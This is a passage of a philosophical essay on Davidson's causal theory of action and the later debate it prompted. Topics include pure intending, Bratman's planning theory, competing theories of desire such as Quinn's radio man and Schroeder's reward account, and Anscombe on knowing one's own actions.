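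Alvin Goldman suggested a more modest response, which is to leave the matter to science. We see a vase only if it causes our visual experience in the right way, and we expect scientists, not philosophers, to describe that process. Perhaps the right way for a reason to cause an action is also for scientists to discover. One question in the teaching notes is whether this would leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It would weaken his argument against them, since he had complained that they could not say what the word adds, but he could still say that it adds a causal connection of some kind.

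Davidson kept the causal theory without a full analysis of intentional action. A complete list of the conditions for intentional action would amount to a law about when people act, and he had thought since 1963 that psychologists could not find such laws. Ferrero adds that, for Davidson, waywardness is a matter of psychology and rationality, so we should not expect to describe it in purely causal terms. *Davidson on Pure Intending* (Hossein Khani, 2021) quotes Davidson as saying that he could not distinguish the right sort of causal process without an account of how people reach decisions when their desires and evidence conflict. He had no such account in 1963.

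### Intending to build a squirrel house

"Intending" (1978) begins with someone who intends to build a squirrel house. He may never have deliberated about it or decided to do it, and he may never pick up a hammer. Davidson calls this *pure intending*. His earlier account could explain what it is to nail boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house, because the primary reason caused an action. But this man intends something without acting, so his intention must be a state he is in, although Davidson had denied in 1963 that intentions are states.

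Davidson argues that something like pure intending must be present in any action that takes much time or preparation, so we can't treat it as an oddity that has little to do with ordinary action. When someone writing the word "action" writes the "a", she already intends to write the rest, and her attitude toward the whole word seems no different from the one she had a moment before she started.

In *Davidson on pure intending*, Speaks (2009) asks why we shouldn't identify an intention with a primary reason. On this view, intending to go to London would just be wanting to do something of a certain kind and believing that going to London is of that kind. One of Davidson's own examples seems to rule this out. He wants to go to London next week, and could go, but he doesn't intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wants more.

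An intention is also not a belief that one will do something. A man pressing hard on his paper may intend to make ten legible carbon copies while doubting that he will manage it. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally. Speaks wonders whether the man really intends to make ten, but Davidson has a better argument, from reasons. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reef the mainsail (reduce its area) because otherwise the boat may capsize. This is an excellent reason to reef the sail, but it is not in itself evidence that she will. A person can also believe that he will do something without intending to, like the unwilling drug addict in Speaks's example who believes that he will take the drug.

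Davidson also rejects the idea that forming an intention is like making a promise to oneself, because someone who changes her mind about what to do does not normally owe herself an apology.

### The all-out judgment

Davidson revised his account of the practical syllogism to explain what an intention is. Suppose that wanting something sweet meant judging that eating anything sweet is desirable, and that wanting to avoid poison meant judging that eating anything poisonous is undesirable. Someone with both wants would then be committed to judging that eating a poisoned sweet is both desirable and undesirable. Davidson avoids this contradiction by saying that a want corresponds to a *prima facie* judgment that an action is desirable *in so far as* it has some feature.

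However many of these judgments a person makes, they do not tell her what to do. She also has to hold that the good features are enough to act on, and Davidson calls this an *all-out* or unconditional judgment. It has the form "this action is desirable", with no "in so far as". If she can act at once, the judgment may simply be the action. If the action is still to come, the judgment is her intention. (Davidson puts no weight on the word "judgment", and does not think that the person need say anything to herself.)

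He had first used this idea in 1969 to explain weakness of will. A smoker might conclude that, all things considered, it would be better not to light a cigarette. Her conclusion is conditional on the considerations she has weighed. If she then judges all-out that smoking this cigarette is desirable, and lights it, she is irrational but has not contradicted herself. Ferrero describes her as violating a *principle of continence*, the principle that we should do what we judge best given all the relevant reasons we have.

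Intentions for the future raise a further puzzle. A man who intends to eat something sweet tomorrow surely does not approve of every possible way of doing so, since some would involve poisoned sweets. Davidson answers that the man judges in light of what he believes about tomorrow, and he doesn't believe that anyone will poison the sweets. This belief is a condition of his having the intention, not part of what he intends. His intention doesn't include the proviso that the sweet isn't poisoned, because such provisos would be endless. If he thought he couldn't eat one safely, he could not intend to eat one.

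On this view an intention is itself a pro attitude, like a want or a felt duty, but an unconditional one. This gives Davidson a better account of how conflicting reasons lead to action, but it does not solve the problem of wayward causes. Speaks considers, for the sake of discussion, the proposal that a person does something intentionally whenever an intention to do it causes her to do it. This correctly excludes the original climber, who had no intention to let go. But it wrongly includes the climber in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, who does intend to let go but is so unnerved by the intention that he loses his hold before he can carry it out.

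### Intentions that settle things

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what it seems best to do, and said it need not be anything like a commitment. The philosopher Michael Bratman disagreed, and argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are the building blocks of plans.

One of his objections concerns choices between equally good options. Suppose Ana can take the nine o'clock or the ten o'clock train to Leeds and thinks them equally good. She settles on the nine. She still thinks the trains equally good, but she now intends to catch the nine and does not intend to catch the ten. If her intention were a judgment about what is desirable, it is hard to see what has changed. One could reply that she must have had some trivial reason to prefer the nine, such as the toss of a coin. But if she judges the nine better only after settling on it, the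 judgment comes too late to be her intention.

Bratman's other objection is that Davidson says little about what intentions do once people have them. After Ana has settled on the nine o'clock train, she sets her alarm and asks her sister to meet her at the station. She stops comparing timetables and turns down a phone call at half past nine. If she had merely judged that catching the train would be desirable, it would be natural for her to reopen the question whenever she thought about it. According to Bratman, her intention commits her to catching it. She can still change her mind, but she needs a reason to reconsider, such as a broken ankle, and until then she plans the rest of her morning around the train.

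Davidson argued against a different kind of commitment. He denied that intending creates an obligation, and Bratman can agree that Ana owes herself no apology if she stays in bed. Davidson could also add to his theory that all-out judgments tend to be stable and to guide later planning. But that would not explain the choice between two equally good trains, which seems to show that settling what to do is more than judging what is best. Most philosophers of action now agree with Bratman that intentions are not reducible to beliefs and desires. Bratman still counts intentions as pro attitudes, but he thinks they control what we do, whereas desires merely influence it.

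### Velleman's missing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman argued that the causal theory of action leaves out the person's own part in acting. On this theory, a want and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement, but the person seems to be only the place where these events happen. A woman digests her lunch because her stomach does certain things, and she takes no further part. The worry is that, on the causal theory, she raises her arm in much the same way.

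Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to clear up a minor disagreement. As they talk, his own remarks grow sharper, and the two part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had turned, without his noticing, into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had caused his sharp remarks. His attitudes caused the quarrel in a way that made sense of it, but he feels that they, rather than he, brought it about. Velleman concludes that since people can disown the attitudes that move them, the attitudes' role in an action does not amount to the person's taking part in it.

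Velleman looked for an attitude that nobody could disown and that could therefore play the agent's role, rather than adding a self that causes things from outside the natural order. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When we weigh our motives, this desire adds its force to the ones that seem to provide the best reasons, and Velleman thinks our taking part consists in this. *Agency and Alienation* rejects this search for an agent among the workings of the mind and proposes that we start from the agent's place in the world.

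Alfred Mele defends the causal theory by denying that it leaves out the agent. He thinks a desire can play the agent's part only metaphorically, because desires can't deliberate or decide as agents do. The agent is the human being who acts. In cases like the quarrel, the human being does take part, though defectively, because he doesn't know what is moving him. Mele also points out that the causal theory was meant to explain intentional action in general, rather than action at its most reflective or self-controlled.

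This seems a good answer on behalf of the causal theory as Davidson stated it. We would still expect Velleman to apologise, even if he said that his resolution had insulted his friend and he had not. But the quarrel still differs from a deliberate break, and a belief and a pro attitude do not explain the difference by themselves. Bratman explains it by saying that people have long-standing policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons, and that acting on those policies is a way of governing oneself. His explanation would add to the causal theory, and it relies on causes of the same general kind.

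### Tearing up a photograph

Rosalind Hursthouse objects in "Arational Actions" (1991) that people do some things intentionally but for no reason. A woman who is furious with a man tears up his photograph. She knows what she is doing and means to do it, but she is not trying to achieve anything by it, and it would be silly to suppose she thinks it will hurt him. Hursthouse calls an action *arational* if the agent does it intentionally, does not do it for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion at the time. Her other examples include ruffling someone's hair out of affection.

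The causalist can reply that the woman does have a primary reason. She has an urge to tear up the photograph and believes that she is tearing it up. She is in the same position as Davidson's idle whistler. Her anger explains why she has the urge, and the urge and the belief cause the tearing. If this is right, Hursthouse has shown only that some actions have no *further* purpose.

Hursthouse would say that this explanation is too thin. Saying that the woman tore up the photograph because she wanted to tells us very little about why she did it. That is true, but a thin explanation can be correct, and this one at least distinguishes her from someone who tears a photograph by accident. Other philosophers offer a fuller explanation, suggesting that expressive actions do have a purpose, which is to give a feeling or a situation a fitting outward form. This would explain why she tears up his photograph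 rather than some other piece of paper, though few angry people would describe their actions this way.

The reply from urges works better for Davidson's 1963 account than for his later one. In 1963 he required only a pro attitude, such as a yen to drink paint. By 1978 he thought that someone who acts intentionally also makes an all-out judgment that the action is desirable. But the woman might say, while tearing the photograph, that nothing about tearing it is desirable. Davidson could insist that she must find it desirable in some sense, since she is doing it intentionally, but then saying that she finds it desirable would add little to saying that she was moved to do it.

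## What kind of state a pro attitude is

Davidson's list of pro attitudes includes a lifelong love of children, an economic prejudice and a sudden desire to touch somebody's elbow. They all help to explain actions in the same way, but it doesn't follow that they are states of the same kind. Fog, a strike and a missing pilot can each explain why a flight is late, though they are different kinds of thing.

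Philosophers usually approach the question through desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup. If she can't, she will feel an urge to make one, find the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, keep thinking about tea, and judge that having some would be good. Many theories of desire hold that wanting tea consists in one of these effects and that the others normally accompany it. Which theory is right hardly matters for Nora, who shows all the effects, but it matters much more for creatures that show only some of them.

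### Being disposed to act

On the most widely held theory, wanting is a matter of being disposed to act. Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But a woman can crave a mango and be unwilling to go out and buy one, so wanting can't require actually trying. Nor is every disposition to do something a want. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith therefore bring in the agent's beliefs:

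- **Dispositional account:** S desires that p if and only if S is disposed to do things that would make it likely that p, provided S's beliefs were true.

The proviso covers people who act on mistaken beliefs. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin drinks a glass of petrol, believing it is gin. Drinking it doesn't get him gin, but it would have if his belief had been true.

Pettit (1998) observes in *Desire* that this kind of account defines desire by what it does together with belief, not by any particular feeling. This suits Davidson well, because a moral principle and a passing urge can both steer what a person does, even though they may feel quite different or like nothing at all. Some philosophers object that the account lumps desires together with judgments about what is good or obligatory, since these seem to move people too. That may be a fair objection to a theory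 of desire, but Davidson deliberately included moral views among the pro attitudes.

A disposition to act can involve a belief without being a want. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him nervous, which disposes him to serve in just that way, but he doesn't want to double fault. One way to exclude such cases is to define a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions that satisfy it, as a heart's function is to pump blood. The player's belief is then not a desire, because its function is not to make him double fault.

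The account also seems to leave out wants that nobody can act on, such as wanting never to have been born. Its defenders can reply that these are mere wishes, or that the person has a disposition to act that a reasonable person is unlikely ever to show. Davidson could accept the first reply without changing his view, since he was interested in attitudes that can move people to act.

It is harder to distinguish desires from beliefs by their dispositions. Smith used the test from the milk example, in which seeing no milk in the fridge ends the belief that there is some but not the desire for it. Petersson (2000), in *Belief & Desire*, defends the general view that beliefs and desires produce action, but doubts that this test works. As Hume noticed, some desires fade when their object is absent. Others last as long as the person perceives what she wants and keep her trying to prolong it, as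 when someone enjoying a party wants to stay.

The case that has troubled philosophers most comes from Warren Quinn (1993). He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not in order to hear anything. As Smithies and Weiss describe the case in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, this behaviour is not a reflex. Someone in this state will go into a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. On the dispositional account he wants to turn on radios, and he seems to satisfy C1 and C2 whenever he turns one on. Yet Quinn could not see how the state gave him any reason to do so. It might help to explain, causally, why he turned on a particular radio, but it did not make doing so sensible.

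Quinn was not sure whether the radio man's state was a desire. Davidson needs an answer, because he held that a primary reason both causes an action and shows that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view. The radio man's state causes his actions but doesn't show that there was anything to be said for them. The man who drinks paint at least has a yen to, which is presumably a craving that he feels. A defender of the dispositional account could consistently say that the radio man wants the radios on and is just very odd, since the account only has to explain what moves people. But this reply keeps only the causal half of what Davidson meant by a reason.

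Philosophers who don't want to give this up have tried to say what the radio man lacks. Quinn and T. M. Scanlon think he sees nothing good in turning on radios. Smith thinks he lacks the usual tendency to *like* things being the way he is disposed to make them. Smithies and Weiss think the prospect of turning on radios doesn't attract him.

### Seeing something good in it

Quinn's diagnosis suggests an old view, perhaps held by Socrates, that to want something is to believe that it is good. Stampe and Graham Oddie hold a weaker version, on which the thing only has to *seem* good:

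- **Evaluative account:** S desires that p if and only if p seems to S to be good in some way.

Stampe argues that a person can consistently say that she believes something is good although it doesn't seem good to her, but not that she wants it although it doesn't seem good to her. Scanlon gives a related account of one kind of desire, in which the thought of something keeps coming back to a person in a favourable light and draws her attention to what counts in favour of it.

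The weaker version also avoids an objection that David Lewis raised against the stronger one. In standard decision theory, how much a person wants to go to a meeting depends on how she expects things to turn out if she goes. Learning that she will go therefore shouldn't change how much she wants to. But it might well change how confident she is that going is good, so the want and the belief cannot always match. Others have replied by restating the view or by doubting that decision theory captures the right notion of desire. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to the weaker version, because it treats wanting as a matter of how things seem rather than of belief.

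In "Intending", Davidson came close to the evaluative account. He said that the natural way to express a desire to improve the taste of a stew is to say something like "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". Other pro attitudes call for other evaluative words, such as "ought". If a smoker says honestly that it is desirable for her to stop, she has some inclination to stop, and she will stop if nothing prevents her, she knows how, and she has no contrary values or desires. Davidson concluded that value judgments, at least implicit ones, can express all pro attitudes.

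This helps explain how a pro attitude can justify an action as well as cause it. A person's evaluation of some kind of action gives her the first premise of a practical syllogism, and the radio man has no such premise. But the account may require a capacity that simpler creatures lack. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they do not seem to represent anything as good. If a rat can want something without representing it as good, it is not obvious why a person can't.

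Urges that people don't endorse are also difficult for the evaluative account. Suppose a man on a bridge has an urge to throw his phone into the river. He thinks it would be stupid, and he would be upset if he did it. On the stronger version of the account, he doesn't want to throw it, because he doesn't believe that throwing it is good. On the weaker version, throwing it may still *seem* good to him, much as a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

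But perhaps throwing the phone doesn't seem good to him, and he just feels pushed to do it. Smithies and Weiss say that an irresistible urge to vomit presents vomiting as inevitable, not as attractive, and his urge might be a little like that. Unlike vomiting, though, throwing the phone would be intentional. An evaluativist could deny that this urge is a pro attitude, but Davidson included urges on his list, and he used the paint drinker to show that a person can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worth doing.

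The other option is to say that throwing the phone seems good to him *in so far as* it is throwing the phone. Davidson's prima facie judgments can take this form. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, gives the example of someone who wants to taste chicken curry and judges that tasting it is good in so far as it is tasting chicken curry. This saves the account, but a judgment with so little content explains very little about what the man on the bridge has that the radio man lacks.

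### Was Davidson a Humean?

Philosophers disagree about whether Davidson thought evaluations guide our pro attitudes or only express them. In *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, written with Claudine Verheggen, Robert Myers argues that Davidson was only half a Humean. On this reading, Davidson accepted a Humean theory of *motivation*, the view that beliefs alone never move anyone. But he rejected the Humean theory of *pro attitudes*, on which a pro attitude toward doing something is just a disposition to do whatever one believes will improve one's chances of doing it. Myers thinks our pro attitudes, taken as a whole, depend on our beliefs about what we have reason to do.

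Myers illustrates this with his own desire to win at chess. He could win by playing weak opponents, but he doesn't, so perhaps he wants to beat credible ones. He could improve his chances by unnerving them, and a Humean might say that he holds back because he also wants a reputation for fair play. Myers replies that he may not be disposed to unnerve them at all. He wants to win because he believes it is good to develop the skills that winning requires, and unnerving people doesn't require those skills.

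Ludwig replies that hardly any modern Humean would accept the simple theory that Myers attacks. Desires compete, and decision theory describes how. Each outcome has a value, V, which reflects how strongly the agent wants it or wants to avoid it. The agent also has a degree of confidence, P, that the outcome will come about if she performs a given action. The expected value of an action *a* is the sum over its possible outcomes:

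EV(a) = P(O₁ given a) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ given a) × V(O₂) + …

It is rational to choose an action for which this sum is highest. Suppose a player gives a value of 10 to improving her skills and 2 to winning. If she plays fairly, she thinks she has a 0.8 chance of improving and a 0.5 chance of winning, which gives (10 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) = 9. If she drums her fingers and sighs at her opponent's moves, she thinks the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives (10 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.9) = 2.8, so she plays fairly. Ludwig would say that her judgment that it is good to develop her skills expresses her desire to develop them and is not the basis of that desire.

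This explains why she doesn't try to unnerve her opponent, but Myers made the stronger claim that the player may not be disposed to *at all*. Ludwig says that a disposition to act is an intention to act, and the player has no such intention. But in the example her wish to win still counts in favour of the sighing, even though her wish to improve outweighs it. A Humean could remove even this slight pull by giving winning for its own sake a value of zero. That may well be right for some players, but others would quite like to win anyway.

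Ludwig seems to have the better case about what Davidson thought. Davidson endorsed decision theory and tried to build it into his account of how we understand other people. Myers cites a passage from "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) in which Davidson warns against treating desire as a special kind of belief. According to Ludwig, Davidson is warning that if we compare accepting "It would be good if poverty were eradicated" with accepting "Poverty is eradicated", we may come to think of desires as beliefs about value, or else conclude that evaluative sentences have no cognitive content. Davidson suggests instead comparing *wanting* poverty to be eradicated with *believing* that it has been. He can say this and still hold that evaluative sentences express pro attitudes.

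Davidson added that there is no simple connection between what people basically prefer and their judgments about moral and other values. Ludwig takes this to mean that different evaluative words express different pro attitudes, since judging an act good is not the same as judging that one ought to do it. If he is right, Davidson's evaluative account and the dispositional account are closer than they look, because the evaluation puts the pro attitude into words and need not be a further state that produces or controls the attitude.

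### The last slice of pizza

Smith's diagnosis and that of Smithies and Weiss both concern how the radio man feels. L. W. Sumner and Chris Heathwood have argued that "want" has two senses, only one of which involves feeling drawn to something. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, calls the two behavioural and attitudinal desire. A person has a behavioural desire for something if she is motivated to bring it about, for whatever reason. She has an attitudinal desire for it if she finds the prospect attractive or welcome. President George H. W. Bush said of a budget compromise with the Democrats, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". He was clearly motivated to compromise, so he must have meant that the compromise did not appeal to him.

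*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) gives an example in which you and a good friend both secretly crave the last slice of pizza. You say you couldn't eat another thing and let your friend have it. You go on craving the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again because you think it was right and selfless.

Heathwood uses the case to test the theory that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. In the behavioural sense, you most wanted your friend to have the slice, and your friend got it. The theory then seems to imply that you did what was best for yourself, when you had made a small sacrifice. Heathwood answers that only attitudinal desires count towards well-being. You felt attracted to the pizza and, presumably, not to going without it.

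An affective account of desire takes the attitudinal sense to be the basic one. Smithies and Weiss give a version of it for *basic* desires, which are those a person does not have for any further reason:

- **Affective account:** S has a basic desire that p if and only if S feels, or is disposed to feel, attracted to the prospect that p or averse to the prospect that not-p.

They restrict it to basic desires because someone may take cod liver oil for her joints without finding anything attractive about swallowing it. They explain her desire for the oil in terms of her desire to avoid joint pain and her belief that the oil will help. They also distinguish attraction from pleasure. A man might look forward to retirement and then find it dull, or dread a cocktail party and enjoy it. (Mogensen, too, thinks that attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state, but he doesn't think that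 such a state has to be conscious.)

This account's main attraction is that it explains what is wrong with the radio man without requiring him to have views about value. Smithies and Weiss argue that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food even if it has no concept of the good. They also mention Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but whose sympathy for Jim gives him a reason to help him escape. In their view, feelings can give reasons because a person can tell by introspection that something attracts her, and this attraction seems to count in the thing's favour. The radio man, by contrast, has to find out about his disposition by watching what he does.

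If the affective account is meant to cover all of Davidson's pro attitudes, the pizza example counts against it. You gave up the slice intentionally and for a reason. The attitude that moved you was something like respect for good manners, and you may have felt no enthusiasm. The same goes for keeping a tedious promise. Smithies and Weiss can allow for these cases because they accept that some reasons may come from evaluative beliefs rather than desires, but then feelings of attraction are not common to all pro attitudes.

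The account may also be too broad. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that have feelings about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way. He thought they had desires, and perhaps they do, but these desires could never move them to act.

It seems best, then, to treat attitudinal desire as one kind of pro attitude. Smithies and Weiss recognise a broader category of motivational states that combine with representations to produce behaviour in both conscious and unconscious creatures. They don't call these states desires, because they think our ordinary idea of a desire includes its giving us a reason. A defender of the dispositional account could accept almost all of this and disagree only about whether to call the states desires.

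### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder doubts that reflecting on our ordinary idea of desire will tell us what desires are. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and he thinks that desire may be similar. His abstract for Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sets out three answers to the question of what is essential to desires. One is that they lead to action, another is that they involve pleasure, and the third is that they open us to reward-based learning. He defends the third:

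- **Reward account:** S desires that p if and only if S uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

Reward-based learning is an unconscious process that changes how likely a creature is to repeat an action. Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets sugar. If its brain treats the sugar as a reward, it strengthens the connections that led to the pressing, and the rat is more likely to press the lever again. On Schroeder's account, the rat wants sugar because its representations of getting sugar have this effect on its learning.

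He argues that in humans and similar animals a single brain structure, the reward system, which releases dopamine, contributes to the various things we associate with desire, including action, pleasure, and some of the ways desires direct our thoughts. If one structure causes all of these, it is reasonable to suppose that desire is that structure and that the familiar signs of desire are its effects.

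Carolyn Morillo had argued similarly from similar evidence but concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she took the release of dopamine to *be* pleasure. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. But both would also be expected if the reward system's activity merely caused pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some evidence for this causal reading, namely that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system and that rats that have lost their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes.

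Schroeder's account also explains why the strength of a person's desire doesn't always match how she acts or feels. A father may do less for his daughter when he is sleepy, and the thought of a dog biting her may upset him more than the thought of her catching chicken pox, even if he thinks the two would be equally bad for her. It would be odd to conclude that he cares less about her welfare when he is sleepy. If his desire is a reward mechanism, its strength can stay the same while its effects vary.

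Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without being disposed to do anything about them, and without feeling pleased when the sun came out or disappointed when it rained. It would only have to represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way. Schroeder accepts this, but many people will find it hard to believe. In any case, a creature that could never act would not have pro attitudes in Davidson's sense, even if it had desires in Schroeder's.

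There is a difficulty in the other direction as well. Davidson's sudden desire to touch somebody's elbow explains why a person touched it, and it seems to do so whether or not she learned anything from the experience. Quinn's description of the radio man doesn't settle what Schroeder should say about him. If the sight of a working radio reinforces whatever the man did to get it working, he wants radios to be on. If his disposition is fixed and nothing about the radios affects what he learns, he doesn't. (Developers also train some AI systems with signals that they call rewards, but it is a further question whether such a system represents anything *as* a reward.)

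### What each account requires of its owner

One could also combine the four accounts and say that to want something is to have enough of the features they describe, though no single one is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such a theory to Davidson, in which the features are grounds for interpreting a creature as having desires. This may be the most natural view of human beings, who usually have the features together. But it does not specify how many are enough, so it leaves open whether a creature with only one or two of them wants anything.

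| Account | What the owner of a desire must have | Does the radio man want the radios on? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Behaviour that its beliefs steer toward an outcome | Yes |
| Evaluative | A judgment or impression that the outcome is good in some way | No |
| Affective | A tendency to feel attracted to the outcome, or averse to its absence | No |
| Reward | Learning that representations of the outcome drive | Only if the radios' being on reinforces what he does |

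Which non-human agents can have pro attitudes depends largely on which of these accounts we choose. A rat probably qualifies on every account except the evaluative one. A company steers its behaviour toward profits, and its directors can issue a statement about why profits are good, but it is hard to believe that the company itself finds the prospect of profits attractive.

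## Whether an agent must know what moves it

A man who volunteers at a hospital every Thursday presumably knows that he is driving there, and he may know why he goes. His reason probably isn't in his mind while he looks for a parking space. People use phrases like "aware of what he is doing" for all three, but Davidson's view of each is different. He denies that an agent must have the attitude in mind at the time. He thinks people usually know why they are acting, though they can be wrong about it. He also seems to think they must know what they are doing, at least under some description, although many readers have taken him to deny this. (Whether a being with no experience at all could want anything is a further question.)

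### Reasons that nobody is thinking about

Since Davidson counts lifelong attitudes such as a love of children among the pro attitudes, an agent probably doesn't need to have a pro attitude in mind to act on it. A father who works nights to pay for his daughter's schooling can be acting out of love for her without spending every shift thinking about her.

An agent can also fail to notice the event that sets off an action. Melden's driver signals because he has noticed his turn coming up. Davidson thinks calling this noticing an experience is an exaggeration, and the driver need not notice that he has noticed anything. Habits and more or less fixed purposes, such as arriving safely, direct the whole drive. In "Intending", Davidson added that someone may come to have an intention so slowly that he can't say when it happened.

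### Poisoning Charles

Davidson discusses knowledge of one's reasons in reply to another argument against the causal theory. The argument is that a person knows her own intentions infallibly, without observation or induction, and nobody can know an ordinary causal relation that way, so the relation between a reason and an action can't be causal.

Davidson denies that agents know infallibly what they are doing or why. Suppose you say, "I am poisoning Charles because I want to save him pain." You may be wrong that you are poisoning Charles, because you may be drinking from the poisoned cup yourself by mistake. You may also be wrong about your reason. If you want both to save Charles pain and to have him out of the way, the less flattering motive may be the one that moved you.

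Davidson accepts that we don't normally have evidence about our own reasons and that it would usually be odd to ask for any, although in rare cases we accept evidence that we were wrong. But he thinks that what we know can still be causal. To know that one thing caused another, we need to know at most that some law covers the case, and a single instance is often enough to persuade us of that.

Davidson shows that knowing a cause doesn't always require a series of observations. The teaching notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* object that this does nothing to explain how we can know, without observing ourselves, what causes our own actions. The objection seems right, because Davidson doesn't explain how a woman with two motives for pouring poison can tell which one made her do it.

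Anscombe thought that a person who gives a start often knows without observation what made her start. She called this sort of causation "mental causality". One example is a face at the window that makes a man knock over a cup. If she is right, people can know some causal relations without observing them, so knowing our reasons in this way can't show that reasons aren't causes. The difference between reasons and causes would have to lie elsewhere, as Anscombe thought it did.

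Anscombe did not think people must know why they act in order to act intentionally. Her question "Why?" still applies to an action when the answer is "for no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it". A man who hides a letter and doesn't know why may still have hidden it intentionally.

### Ten carbon copies

Anscombe's question "Why?" does not apply if the agent can answer "I didn't know I was doing that". A man who knows he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's, is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe therefore required an agent to know what he is doing under every description under which he does it intentionally. She also thought he must know it without observation.

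*Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea of knowledge without observation to Wittgenstein's remarks about how we know the position of our own limbs. You can normally say whether your legs are crossed without looking. Anscombe extended the idea to intentional action. She held that someone who is opening a window can say so without watching her hands. Knowledge without observation is not enough to make a movement intentional, however, because people also know in this way that their body has jerked as they were falling asleep.

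This is harder to believe when the action extends beyond the agent's body. Anscombe imagines a man directing a building project that he cannot see. She says he knows what is being built because he is giving the orders, and she calls this *practical knowledge*. But the workers may not be carrying out his orders. If the building doesn't match them, the mistake is in the building, much as the shopper's mistake was in buying margarine and not in his list. That explains where the mistake is, but it is less clear why we should say the man *knows* what is being built, since he would give the same orders if the workers had all gone home.

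Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, states the requirement as follows:

- **Knowledge thesis:** Necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if she knows that she is doing it.

Davidson used the man making ten carbon copies to show that intending is not believing, and he also uses him as a counterexample to this thesis. The man does not believe with any confidence that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Knowing something involves believing it, so if he is in fact making ten copies, he is doing so intentionally without knowing it.

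Davidson also describes a man who writes a will to provide for his children but doubts until his death that it will work. Some people would object that nobody can now be providing for future welfare, so Davidson also gives the example of the carbon copies.

The example was influential. Özaltun writes that for a while philosophers largely gave up trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge of it. Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, says that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of the example. He considers another objection even more powerful: while someone is still acting, there is not yet any fact about whether she will succeed, so she can't know that she is bringing about what she intends.

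Kneer's second objection seems weaker than Davidson's example. A woman can be crossing the road even if a bus hits her before she reaches the other side, so she can know that she is crossing without knowing that she will arrive. This point is less helpful against Davidson's carbon copy example. Each stroke of the pen either marks the tenth sheet at that moment or doesn't, and the man doesn't know which, so his doubt is about what he is doing now.

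Anscombe's defenders can ask whether the man means to check the bottom sheet. If he will never check it and would do nothing if it were blank, producing the tenth copy looks more like luck than like something he did intentionally. If he means to check it and write the page out again as many times as needed, he is engaged in making ten copies and knows it, even if he doubts that the first attempt is working. On this view, he lacks knowledge only in the version where he also fails to act intentionally. *What Is the Moral of Davidson's Carbon Copier?* also defends Anscombe's thesis.

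But there seem to be versions in between. The man may have only one stack of paper and one chance, and press as hard as he can because he knows that harder strokes go through more sheets. If he makes ten copies, he does so through skill and effort. It would be strange to say that he made the top eight intentionally and the last two by accident, just because he was less confident about those two. *Practical Knowledge*, a commentary on the part of Anscombe's book about this kind of knowledge, also concludes that knowing one's act is not a strict requirement for acting intentionally.

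### Hunter on Davidson and Anscombe

Davidson's carbon-copy example has led many people to think that he saw no need for agents to be aware of their actions at all. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, finds this reading in Mele, Frankfurt and Frederick Stoutland. On this reading, a movement is an action only because of what caused it, and the agent's awareness of it at the time is irrelevant.

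Hunter argues that this is a mistake. Just after introducing the carbon copies in "Agency" (1971), Davidson writes that an action must be intentional under some description, which he thinks requires that what the agent does is "known to him under some description". The copier knows that he is writing, even though he doesn't know that he is making ten copies.

Davidson applies this even to actions that people can't describe well. You probably couldn't say how your fingers move when you tie your shoelaces. But you know that you are moving them in just the way required to tie your shoelaces, and Davidson counts this as knowing what you are doing with your body. He admits that such descriptions tend to be trivial.

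Hunter distinguishes two claims:

- **Completeness:** If a person performs an action, she believes of it that it is D, for *every* description D under which it is intentional.
- **Singularity:** If a person performs an action, she believes of it that it is D, for *some* description D under which it is intentional.

The carbon-copy example is evidence only against Completeness. Hunter finds good evidence that Davidson accepted Singularity and no evidence that he rejected it. He also thinks that Anscombe rejected Completeness, since she says that people often fail to achieve what they ultimately want, such as health or pleasure. She thinks it is necessarily rare for someone to be wrong about what he is doing under its more *immediate* descriptions. So the two philosophers seem to agree that a person can act while unaware of much of what he is accomplishing, but not all of it.

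Hunter's case for Singularity is convincing. He has less evidence that Davidson thought this awareness was independent of observation. Davidson mentions that view without endorsing or denying it, and Hunter takes Davidson's silence as a sign of agreement. Hunter also argues that it would be odd to know without observation *why* something is happening but not *that* it is happening. Perhaps it would be odd, but Davidson may not have considered the question.

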